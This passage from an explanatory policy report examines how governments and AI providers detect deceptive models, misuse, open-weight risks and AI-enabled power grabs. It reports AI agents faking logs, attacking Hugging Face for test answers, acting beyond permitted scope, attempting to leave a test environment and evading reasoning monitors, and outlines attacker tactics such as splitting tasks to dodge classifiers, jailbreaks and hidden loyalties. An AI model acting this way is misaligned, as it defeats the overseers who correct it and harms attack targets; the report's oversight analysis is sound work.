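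Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a method. One company could hire experts to study its training records for months, while another could ask a consultant to confirm that its monitoring software was switched on. Both could claim to have met the deadline, but only the first audit would have much chance of finding a deceptive system.

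OpenAI presents its four agreements as part of its commitments under the accord. Apollo's two reports will be public, so the government can read them as anyone can, but OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be removed. Mowshowitz quotes terms that bar OpenAI from asking for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable, and that let Apollo explain how removals affect its conclusions. The summer pilot was less open. OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not say what the company had removed.

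A government tester can look for deception first-hand, but it depends on the company's terms. OpenAI temporarily asked UK AISI to use only OpenAI models to process GPT-6 Astra's full reasoning. According to Exame, the institute said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. It also warned that models from the same family may have similar blind spots, so the restriction may have hidden mistakes that another company's model would have caught.

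A better rule would give a public authority the full assessment in confidence, with a list of what the company withheld. Officials could then judge whether a reassuring conclusion was based on months of records or on a few tests that the model might have recognised as tests.

### Will a deceptive system make mistakes?

Some people think a deceptive system would give itself away before it could do serious harm, because deception requires consistent success and one mistake may be enough to expose it. Suppose that monitors have a 5% chance of noticing each covert action. After 50 independent actions, the chance that they have noticed at least one is

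1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

The incidents of 2026 offer some evidence that testing can catch such a system, since evaluation awareness did not stop GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Astra from failing. Agents at OpenAI faked parts of their logs, but investigators still found out. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra sometimes acknowledged in its reasoning that an action was outside the permitted scope but took it anyway. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests showed that it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits or describe its work accurately.

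Ordinary use gives a model more chances to misbehave. OpenAI found problems this way when it deployed a model to its own staff in stages. IT Brief UK quotes the company as saying that tests before deployment are essential, but "deployment reveals behaviors they miss". OpenAI's monitors could catch these problems because the model was doing real work with limited access.

The opposing view is that the detected cases come from less capable deceivers. If a more capable one reduced the chance of detection to 0.5% per action, monitors would notice at least one of 50 actions only about 22% of the time. A list of detected cases cannot show how many were missed. The sharp rise in models' control over their reasoning suggests that the chance of detection could fall quickly. *Astra Is Hard To Monitor* predicts that within a year, monitoring a model's reasoning will very probably no longer be adequate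 for the purposes developers now use it for.

The incidents are better evidence about today's models than about later ones. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were apparently looking for test answers, and much of what they did was easy to see once someone looked. We can therefore learn little from their mistakes about a system that mainly tries to avoid detection.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* reports that Pachocki expects current auditing methods to deteriorate further as models become more aware of tests. He wants developers to agree not to cross certain capability limits until they can monitor AI behaviour more reliably, for example with a successor to today's monitoring of written reasoning. Governments could enforce such limits only if they could check both a model's progress and the company's claim that the new monitoring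 works.

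## Who would notice a user preparing an attack with AI?

A person planning an attack hides their intention but usually leaves records with other people. Using a commercial chatbot leaves an account and a series of prompts with the company that runs it. A supplier may receive an order for equipment or biological material. If the plan involves breaking into a network, the target's security staff may notice the intruder.

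Anyone in a position to notice an attack being prepared sees only part of the plan. The target sees an intrusion but often cannot tell whether AI was involved. The supplier knows what a customer ordered but not what the customer asked a chatbot. Governments mostly depend on what these parties report, unless an agency already has a reason to watch the user.

AI providers now hold evidence that governments once had to piece together from recovered hardware and public sources. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group test-fired a guided rocket and within hours asked Claude why the test had failed. Radar might have detected the launch, but not the group's exchanges with Claude. But Anthropic could see only the work that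 involved Claude, and the group had already built simulation tools that could run without it.

### From a blocked prompt to a ban

Detection often begins with classifiers, small AI systems that check requests and answers during a conversation and can block them. Providers also search stored records for patterns of misuse. Human investigators can then check, for example, what else the user asked, whether the account's email address looks randomly generated, and whether the connection runs through servers that banned accounts have used. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned at least 832 accounts for cyber misuse that its automated safeguards and investigators had found.

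In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes spread, in ways that could make it more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The researchers appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. This combination worried Anthropic's staff enough to investigate further, even though the classifier had already blocked every related exchange.

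A platform gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. After the platform was discovered, Anthropic banned the accounts and told government authorities and the other AI companies affected. The platform's operator regained access within days, and later changed the software to send more permissive models the prompts that Claude would refuse. The authorities learned of a research programme that worried Anthropic, but the bans did not stop it.

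AI providers largely decide for themselves whether to tell the authorities about a suspicious user. Anthropic says it shares intelligence "where appropriate". Neither California's incident law nor the voluntary federal practices of October 2026 would normally cover a user who has planned an attack but not yet harmed anyone. A company can therefore close a suspicious account without telling any government, and the user can open another elsewhere.

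### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives an unusually full account of how a provider detected an attack. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its coding agent, Claude Code, and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it named GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful of them.

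The attackers told Claude they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own, such as scanning a network or checking a password. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

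The disguise worked long enough for the group to launch its campaign, but sustained activity eventually exposed the group. At the campaign's peak, it made thousands of requests, several per second. A monitor that looked at the whole account had much more evidence than one that checked each request separately, which could have missed the campaign.

Anthropic then investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them, notifying affected organisations and sharing information with authorities. It did not publish when it first contacted a government or when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot calculate the exact lead time. The authorities apparently knew by late September. The public found out on 13 November, when Anthropic published its findings about two months after detecting the campaign.

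The warning came too late to prevent intrusions at the organisations the group had already breached. Anthropic also found signs that the attackers had handed their access to other teams, and a ban on Claude accounts would not affect that access. The remaining targets, probably more than 20, may have had time to protect themselves.

Some attacks in 2026 took far less than ten days. Anthropic's later report describes criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group who used a single stolen developer token to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A provider can stop an attack that fast only if its software acts before a person has finished investigating.

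### A hundred dangerous users among 1.2 billion

Attackers are rare among a chatbot's users, so even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that a service has 1.2 billion weekly users and 100 of them are dangerous. Its monitor catches 95% of the dangerous users and wrongly flags one innocent user in 10,000. Each week it produces

100 × 0.95 = 95 true alarms

and

1,200,000,000 × 0.0001 = 120,000 false alarms.

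Fewer than one alarm in 1,000 is real. At ten minutes per alarm, the company would need about 500 full-time reviewers to read them all. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 99% would catch only four more dangerous users, while cutting the false alarm rate by 90% would leave reviewers with 108,000 fewer files to read.

A second filter can do this. Suppose it examines each flagged user's full history and keeps the flag on 90% of the dangerous users and one in 1,000 of the innocent ones. The last row of the table shows a weaker version that keeps the flag on one innocent user in 20, because the same features that caused false alarms in the first monitor also cause them in the second.

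| Monitoring | Dangerous users flagged | Innocent users flagged | Share of alarms that are real | Review time per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor only | 95 | 120,000 | 0.08% | 20,000 hours |
| With a good second filter | About 86 | 120 | 42% | 34 hours |
| With a second filter that makes similar mistakes | About 86 | 6,000 | 1.4% | 1,000 hours |

With the good second filter, one person could read every file in a week, but the system would miss about 14 dangerous users instead of five. The last row may be closer to reality in biology, because a vaccine researcher's questions can look alarming both individually and together.

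Searching a smaller group also helps. If a tip narrows the search to 10,000 accounts, ten of them dangerous, the first monitor alone would produce nine or ten true alarms and about one false one. Providers do receive such tips. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation into a Cambodian scam network that began with a lead from WhatsApp. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions in rival countries and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, so people still had to make difficult judgements even within a well-chosen group.

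The right balance also depends on what happens after an alarm. Blocking a request usually does little harm to an innocent user, so a provider can err on the side of blocking, but a referral to the police could do that user real harm. A government that demanded every first-stage alarm would receive 120,000 files a week, nearly all of them about innocent people, and would probably find fewer attackers than if it received only the 206 that passed a good second filter.

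These figures all hold only if the monitor sees enough of what each user is doing. Anthropic found that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian group building malware, but its safeguards were less consistent when the group split the work into smaller sessions. A patient attacker could therefore push the detection rate well below 95%.

### Stolen keys and missing records

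A provider can also mistake one user for another. Businesses connect their software to a model with an API key, a credential that identifies the customer and charges its account. Someone who steals a key can run attacks at the customer's expense and under the customer's name. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen keys. The attacker's software switched between the keys and mixed its traffic with that of their owners.

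Resellers cause a similar problem. Anthropic found that what looked like a single account was a relay that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages in days. One customer had used it to draft an entire grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. An investigator who treated all of those messages as one person's work would see a mixture of projects and could easily miss the orthopoxvirus work.

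Some business customers have zero data retention, meaning the provider does not keep their prompts. This protects trade secrets and personal information but leaves investigators with no history to search. The chikungunya platform used a zero-retention service to hide its content. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required 30 days of data retention so it could study attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, and acknowledged that this was a real drawback for customers.

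Users can also divide a project among several companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. Each company might see only a harmless fragment, and only someone who could compare their records would recognise the attack. Providers already share some findings, but usually after one of them has become suspicious. If users run their own models, no provider sees their prompts.

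Anthropic has concluded that advanced help with biology requires checks on who the user is, including access programmes for trusted researchers. Such checks would make fake accounts and resellers less useful. They would also leave providers to decide which scientists are legitimate, and might exclude researchers at small or little-known institutions.

### Why biology leaves fewer traces

A cyberattack must reach the target's computers, where it may leave unusual logins, altered files or unexplained traffic. Hugging Face detected OpenAI's agents this way without help from OpenAI. Defenders can also reveal parts of an operation that the AI provider does not see. In July 2026, Microsoft described how hackers were tampering with hotel Wi-Fi to deliver malware to guests. Anthropic had observed the operation from the provider's side, and reported in September that a Russian group had used Claude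 in attacks by the same method.

These traces are becoming less reliable. The Russian group's AI agents tested its malware against security products and rebuilt it until the products could not detect it. Even so, smaller intrusions often come before a large cyberattack, and each gives someone a chance to notice.

A person preparing a biological attack may work for months without touching anyone else's property. The first sign outside the laboratory could be a patient in hospital. Even then, doctors might not suspect an attack, because deliberately releasing a virus that already circulates, such as chikungunya, would look much like a natural outbreak. Conversations with a model and purchases of materials are therefore more important as warnings of biological attacks than of cyberattacks.

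They are also harder to interpret. In May 2026, Anthropic found that a researcher had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The work could have helped scientists recognise a natural pandemic strain early, or helped someone create an artificial one. Anthropic banned the accounts in its five biological cases but does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

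Press coverage was less cautious. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication and called them "chilling examples". The headline's "blocked" fits the chikungunya request, but in two of the other cases researchers worked on venoms and toxins largely without interference. Anthropic had designed its classifier to keep known weapons of mass harm away from novices, not to judge expert research on new compounds.

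Even the user may not know the purpose of the work. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive science. If a similar programme used a commercial model today, its scientists could answer a provider's questions honestly and still mislead it. Providers are more likely to catch an amateur who states a violent aim than a government laboratory with a plausible medical project.

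### Screening DNA orders

Some biological attacks would require synthetic DNA, which specialist companies make to order. Before shipping, a supplier can compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and check that the customer is a genuine researcher. If something looks wrong, the supplier can ask what the order is for, refuse it or tell the authorities. It might therefore notice a planned attack even if the AI provider didn't.

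Many large suppliers of synthetic DNA voluntarily screen their orders. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, has estimated that its own members account for about 80% of the world's commercial capacity. A buyer with bad intentions would look for a supplier in the other 20%.

The legal basis for screening synthetic DNA orders was weak at the start of 2026. A 2024 US framework told recipients of federal research money to buy only from suppliers that screen orders, but it did not cover privately funded buyers. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a new version. Britain's guidance, also from 2024, is voluntary. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025, but authorities cannot enforce them until they become law.

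Screening also has technical gaps. Short pieces of DNA are harder to identify, suppliers cannot routinely see what a customer has bought elsewhere, and some laboratories own machines that make DNA. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. Updated software caught most, but not all, of the redesigned versions.

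Order screening is therefore most useful against people who don't have access to a laboratory's existing materials, who are also the most likely to need a chatbot's help. It would probably have revealed little about the bird flu researcher, whose group apparently already had access to virus samples.

### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, US officials received a warning that a weakness in an AI model's safeguards could allow misuse, before anyone had reported an attack. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June as a version of its Mythos model that was safe enough for general use. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way around some of the model's safeguards, and told Anthropic.

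The news reached the government partly by chance. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on 11 June during a scheduled call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not only Anthropic's.

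Officials might have heard anyway. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Anthropic had told the government about the release several times beforehand, and a source close to the company said officials had not objected.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version for trusted partners with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone. Officials acted within about a day of Jassy's call, which was very fast compared with how governments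 responded to other warnings in 2026.

Whether they understood the warning is disputed. Anthropic later tested the technique on other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same software flaws, and that every model tested could write the one working demonstration of an attack. Anthropic also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask.

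The administration's supporters say Anthropic was too confident. One source told Axios that the company could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. An official said the government had spent hours that Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, but a source at the company described a 1 p.m. call that gave it 90 minutes to comply.

The government and Anthropic had already clashed over military uses of Claude. Herrera and Nolan relay a report that the National Security Agency wanted emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out. David Sacks, an administration adviser, denied that the order was related to the earlier disputes, according to Tom's Hardware. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, notes that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, which suggests its concern extended beyond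 Anthropic.

The technical evidence favours Anthropic's view that the jailbreak gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. But most of that evidence comes from Anthropic or a specialist it consulted, and officials have not published a detailed case for the other side. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests than before.

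It was hard to judge the danger from the warning because nobody had agreed on how to measure a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic has since begun work on a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would measure how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. Amazon's discovery might have scored low on the first measure, and officials could then have asked for a fix without forcing the model offline for 18 days.

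Anthropic also promised to quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to share its threat reports before publishing them. Officials would then depend less on a chance remark during a phone call. But Anthropic would still decide which jailbreaks were significant, and in June it considered this one minor.

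## What can governments still see once a model's weights are public?

When the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic switched the model off for every user. No company can do that with an open-weight model, because anyone can download the trained parameters and run them on their own machine. When the French developer Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4 in October, Pierre Stock, a vice president at the company, said that once a model is out, "it's impossible to contain access" (CNA, *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users*).

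### What a download removes

When someone runs a downloaded model privately, no provider has an account or prompt history for them. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) explains that monitoring, bans and blocking filters all require control over access to the model. A developer that publishes the weights gives up that control permanently, because people can copy and share the files.

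Safeguards trained into the model are also easy to remove. In Mistral's own tests, Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. That figure does not apply to altered copies of the model.

Incidents may also go unreported. California's reporting duty falls on the developer, which normally can't know what happens on other people's servers. Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* reports that Stock told Reuters Large 4 had tried to go beyond its testing environment and that Mistral had prevented it. If the model tried this on a private machine with weaker isolation, the operator might not notice. An operator who was planning an attack would have a strong reason not to report it.

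### One server is enough

Mistral released a preview of Large 4 through its own service on 6 October and promised to publish the weights by the end of the month. Cybernews gave the planned date as 27 October, but the weights appeared on Hugging Face on 29 October.

The model has about 1.05 trillion parameters, according to menow.fr's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Large 4*. If each one takes up four bits, or half a byte, the weights need

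1.05 × 10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 525 gigabytes.

A server with eight 80-gigabyte chips has 640 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the weights and leave 115 gigabytes for working memory and any extra data that the compressed format stores. Mistral's examples also use eight chips. Mistral made its compressed version for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, but older chips could probably run it too, since Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512-NVFP4* describes how to run the four-bit version of the model's predecessor on them.

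Thresholds for training runs don't cover that server, because running a finished model involves no training. The server also uses too little power to stand out.

Some open-weight models need more hardware. *Kimi K3’s Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At four bits each, the parameters would take up 1,400 gigabytes, more than two such servers can hold. That would rule out most hobbyists, but not a well-funded criminal group.

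### What remains visible

A government can see the release itself and can download the model to test it. It may also be able to learn who else downloaded it, because the hosting site can record downloads. These records are not a reliable guide to who uses the model, since someone may download it and never use it, or pass it to a hundred people.

Many users pay a hosting company to run the model instead of downloading the weights. That company can keep user accounts and monitor prompts, much as the developer of a closed model does. Mistral's licence requires a separate agreement from anyone who offers Large 4 as a service, so Mistral should know its legitimate hosts, although criminals can ignore the licence.

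A government could also regulate hosts. According to The Week's *AI*, US officials considered an order in 2025 that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Hosts would have had a strong reason to watch how customers used the models. But if the rule made hosting too risky, some customers would move to private copies, and the authorities would lose the records hosts had kept.

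Cloud providers can see less when customers rent bare chips and install a model themselves. The provider knows who is paying and how busy the chips are, but it may not know which model is running or for what purpose.

Victims can still notice an intrusion, and DNA suppliers can still notice a suspicious order, but it would be harder to connect the attack to a model. OpenAI's own records linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach. If the attackers had used an open-weight model on their own server, the developer would have had no such records, and investigators might have had to find and seize the server.

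Few countries seem well prepared to oversee models whose weights are public. For *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, examined public information about 24 countries. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for sharing reports of incidents and near misses, or under an indicator that covers open-source AI governance, data governance and supply-chain security. Because that indicator is so broad, it is only a rough guide to how countries handle open-weight models.

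### What government tests have found

Governments do not need a developer's permission to test a published model. In April 2026, CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, on rented cloud chips and tested it on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The tasks in two of the benchmarks were not public, so DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained the model on them.

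CAISI combined the results by treating each model as a student and each task as an exam question. The chance that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI then converted ability into a score on which every extra 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 3^2.3, or about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

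The estimated lag depends heavily on the test. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, its model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI, which had committed to its benchmarks in advance, put the lag at about eight months. UK AISI tested only hacking, using 70 short tasks and its simulated company network, The Last Ones. It also tested GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Zhipu.

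| Open-weight model | Who measured it, and how | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, on its own selection of benchmarks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, across five subjects | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, on short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, on The Last Ones | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
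| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, on short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, on The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

UK AISI considers the network results weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. The models' safeguards barely affected the tests.

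UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July and published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before it planned to publish the weights. They used The Last Ones and ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning each of 41 flaws found in the Chrome browser's V8 engine into a working attack. The table gives the results reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

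| Measure | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws that gave full control of the target, out of 41 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average steps completed in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

The institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards for these tests, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. The public versions of the American models block many of the requests that Kimi K3 accepts, so the gap may be smaller for an attacker than the table suggests.

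Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. One success is too few to estimate its reliability, and the true rate could plausibly be below 1% or above 40%. If it were 10%, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. But a real company with active defenders might notice the first few failures. Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence, as TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack* reports.

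### The lag as warning time

If open-weight models follow closed ones after a fairly regular delay, a government can test today's best closed model to forecast the capabilities of later open-weight models. Ball writes that watching the frontier gives the state a "preview" of what many more people, including malicious ones, will soon be able to do. UK AISI describes the delay as time in which defenders with access to the most capable closed models can prepare.

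In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated the general lag at about four months. UK AISI's estimate of four to seven months applies only to hacking and is based on the two Chinese models in the table. AISI's internal tests had found a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, so the warning time may be getting shorter.

Officials already make such forecasts. In June 2026, Andrew Strait of UK AISI said open models might be only five to seven months behind frontier models (Figueiredo 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). Claude Mythos Preview was announced on 7 April, so on that estimate an open-weight equivalent would arrive between early September and early November. The open-weight model Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in July, before that window, though its average attempt got through fewer steps than Mythos Preview's.

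The same method applies to GPT-6 Astra, which solved UK AISI's harder Zero Energy range. OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September 2026. With a lag of four to seven months, a comparable open-weight model would appear between early January and early April 2027. UK AISI published the Zero Energy result on 1 December, so an organisation that first heard of the danger then would have one to four months to prepare. Officials who saw the result earlier would have more time.

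### When the forecast fails

The past lag between closed and open-weight models may not hold for the next model. UK AISI warns that its estimate of the lag does not predict whether open-weight developers will match the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The lag could grow if those jumps depended on methods that are hard to copy. If thieves published a closed model's weights, the lag for that model would disappear.

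It could also shrink if developers learn to copy a closed model by training on its answers, a method called distillation. The White House claimed that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 this way from Anthropic's Fable model. The Semafor opinion article *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* notes that some AI experts doubt the claim.

The forecast depends on someone testing the closed model. If a company keeps its best model internal and never gives it to government testers, an open-weight rival could be the first public sign of a new ability. But officials who test a closed model months before its release can get more warning than the lag between public releases would suggest.

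A lag measured in one field may not apply to another. UK AISI says its cyber results don't support conclusions about other abilities, so a government cannot assume it has four to seven months before open-weight models match closed ones in biology.

An open-weight model can also become more dangerous after its release, as users train it further or connect it to better tools. More people will probably be able to afford to run a comparable model, too. Ball expects any costly capability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. A government therefore needs to keep testing important open-weight models, even if their developers never update them.

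### Is it enough time to prepare?

Four to seven months is enough to install software updates, and probably enough to search important programs for unknown flaws. But the best tools for that search may be the closed models, and Anthropic gave only a small group of partners access to Mythos Preview. A hospital outside that group would get the warning but couldn't use the model to search its own software. Replacing equipment too old to update may take longer than seven months.

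Governments are slower to prepare for biological misuse. If a trial of a closed model took as long as the 2025 trial of laboratory novices, open-weight models might catch up with it before the results appeared. New rules on DNA screening, such as the overdue American framework, can take even longer.

Governments could instead prepare before a closed model shows the dangerous ability. Semafor's article argues that they should start now, because trying to enforce a ban on powerful downloadable models would be futile. Its author doubts that Chinese open-weight models can do much damage yet. Kimi K3's success on The Last Ones makes that view less reassuring for small, poorly defended networks, though its ExploitBench scores are consistent with it.

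### Inspection without permission

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer control who examines the model. OpenAI could restrict how UK AISI processed GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, but a developer cannot impose such conditions on an institute that has downloaded the weights and runs them itself. Outsiders can study the model's internal workings, repeat one another's experiments and re-examine the same version years later. UK AISI's Model Transparency team relies on open weights for some of its research.

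Public weights also help smaller governments, which may have no agreement with any frontier developer. At the developers' advertised prices, one full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A government would still need a suitable test network and people who could interpret the results.

Open weights also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its response to the attack by OpenAI's agents, according to *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026), a commentary that opposes an American ban on Chinese models. A defender who holds a copy of a model doesn't risk suddenly losing access to it.

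These gains are real, but they mostly concern what a model can do, and they do not replace the account records that might show who is planning an attack. Giving up those records for outside scrutiny looks worthwhile when a model adds little to what criminals can already do, since there is less misuse to miss and outside researchers may find faults that the developer overlooked. Ball judged in April 2025 that the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed their added risks, but that this could change. Losing the records would matter much more for a model that could help a novice cause mass deaths, because the weights could not be recalled once the danger was discovered.

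A government therefore gains most from testing a model before its weights are public. Mistral planned to give authorities a less restricted version of Large 4 first, and released the weights 23 days after the preview. It then published an upgraded version, so the authorities may not have tested exactly what the public received. The public assessment of Kimi K3 came four days before the planned release, and the developer was free to ignore it.

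## Would anyone see a company or a government using AI to seize power?

A government can't watch everyone who has a copy of an open-weight model. But a power grab would more likely depend on a model that very few people control, and those people might run the government.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, examines how a small group could use AI to take over a country, even an established democracy. AI could replace the people whose cooperation a coup once needed, secretly serve someone, or give a few people abilities that nobody else has.

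### Fewer accomplices, fewer witnesses

People who seize power have usually needed many others to cooperate. AXRP's *46* (2025), a podcast interview with Davidson, covers both military coups and executive coups, in which an elected leader removes the limits on their own power. Both kinds require soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running. If AI systems could do this work and obeyed only one leader, that leader would no longer need other people's cooperation.

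Replacing people also removes witnesses. Suppose that a plot needs 1,000 people and that each has a 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004, or about 1 in 23,000.

If AI does most of the work and only 20 people know, each with an independent 1% chance of speaking out, the chance of keeping the secret rises to 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%. The true figures would differ, because real plotters choose people they trust and one person's decision to speak may encourage others. But a government that relies on worried insiders to report a plot would still lose most of those insiders.

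An AI system with a hidden loyalty works normally for its users while secretly advancing someone else's interests. For example, an army might buy software that performs well for years and then obeys the seller's chief executive during a crisis. The loyalty could also be to a politician, a foreign government or a rogue employee. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that researchers can already train simple hidden loyalties into open-weight models that outsiders fail to uncover by questioning the models.

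Exclusive access would let a few people use a model that is much better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons development or strategy. Stix and colleagues worry that this could happen inside an AI company. If the company's internal models sped up their own improvement, it could gain power that outsiders had no way to notice.

*New 80k problem profile*, a post by Hadshar, explains that some researchers mostly fear a company head seizing power, others fear a head of state doing so, and others think economic forces could concentrate power without anyone seeking it. In that last case, officials would have no secret plan to discover and would have to decide when ordinary commercial success had become dangerous.

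### Is this likely?

An interviewer at the careers advice group 80,000 Hours told Hadshar that such stories can sound like science fiction and asked whether checks and balances would prevent a seizure of power. They might, but courts and legislatures often take months to respond, and a leader with a large AI workforce could act much faster.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects that concentrated power is not by itself a catastrophe. Anyone predicting one should explain how the power becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. This is harder to explain when a company holds the power. A chief executive with the best hacking model would still face an army, the police and rival companies, and officials could cut the power to the company's data centres. A head of government already commands the army and appoints many of the people who are supposed to correct abuses,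 and so seems to need a smaller advance in AI to seize power.

Armies and ministries still depend on people, and replacing enough of them with AI could take many years. Hidden loyalties in AI systems and exclusive access to those systems could become dangerous sooner, because both could add to the power of people who already hold high office.

Plotters would also have to trust their own AI. If they had removed the people who could restrain it, a misaligned system could keep the power for itself. That risk might deter a careful leader, but an overconfident or desperate one might go ahead.

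Banerjee (2026) argues in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* that defenders have structural advantages against hidden loyalties, though they still have work to do. For example, a developer can control who edits its training data. This helps against a spy or a disgruntled engineer, but much less if the developer's own leaders order the change. The threat table in *AI Integrity* (2026) lists foreign states, insiders, misaligned AI and terrorists. It describes insiders as limited to their individual access, but a chief executive can usually get around that limit by giving orders to others.

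### Traces of a power grab

| Mechanism | Possible traces | Who could see them | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
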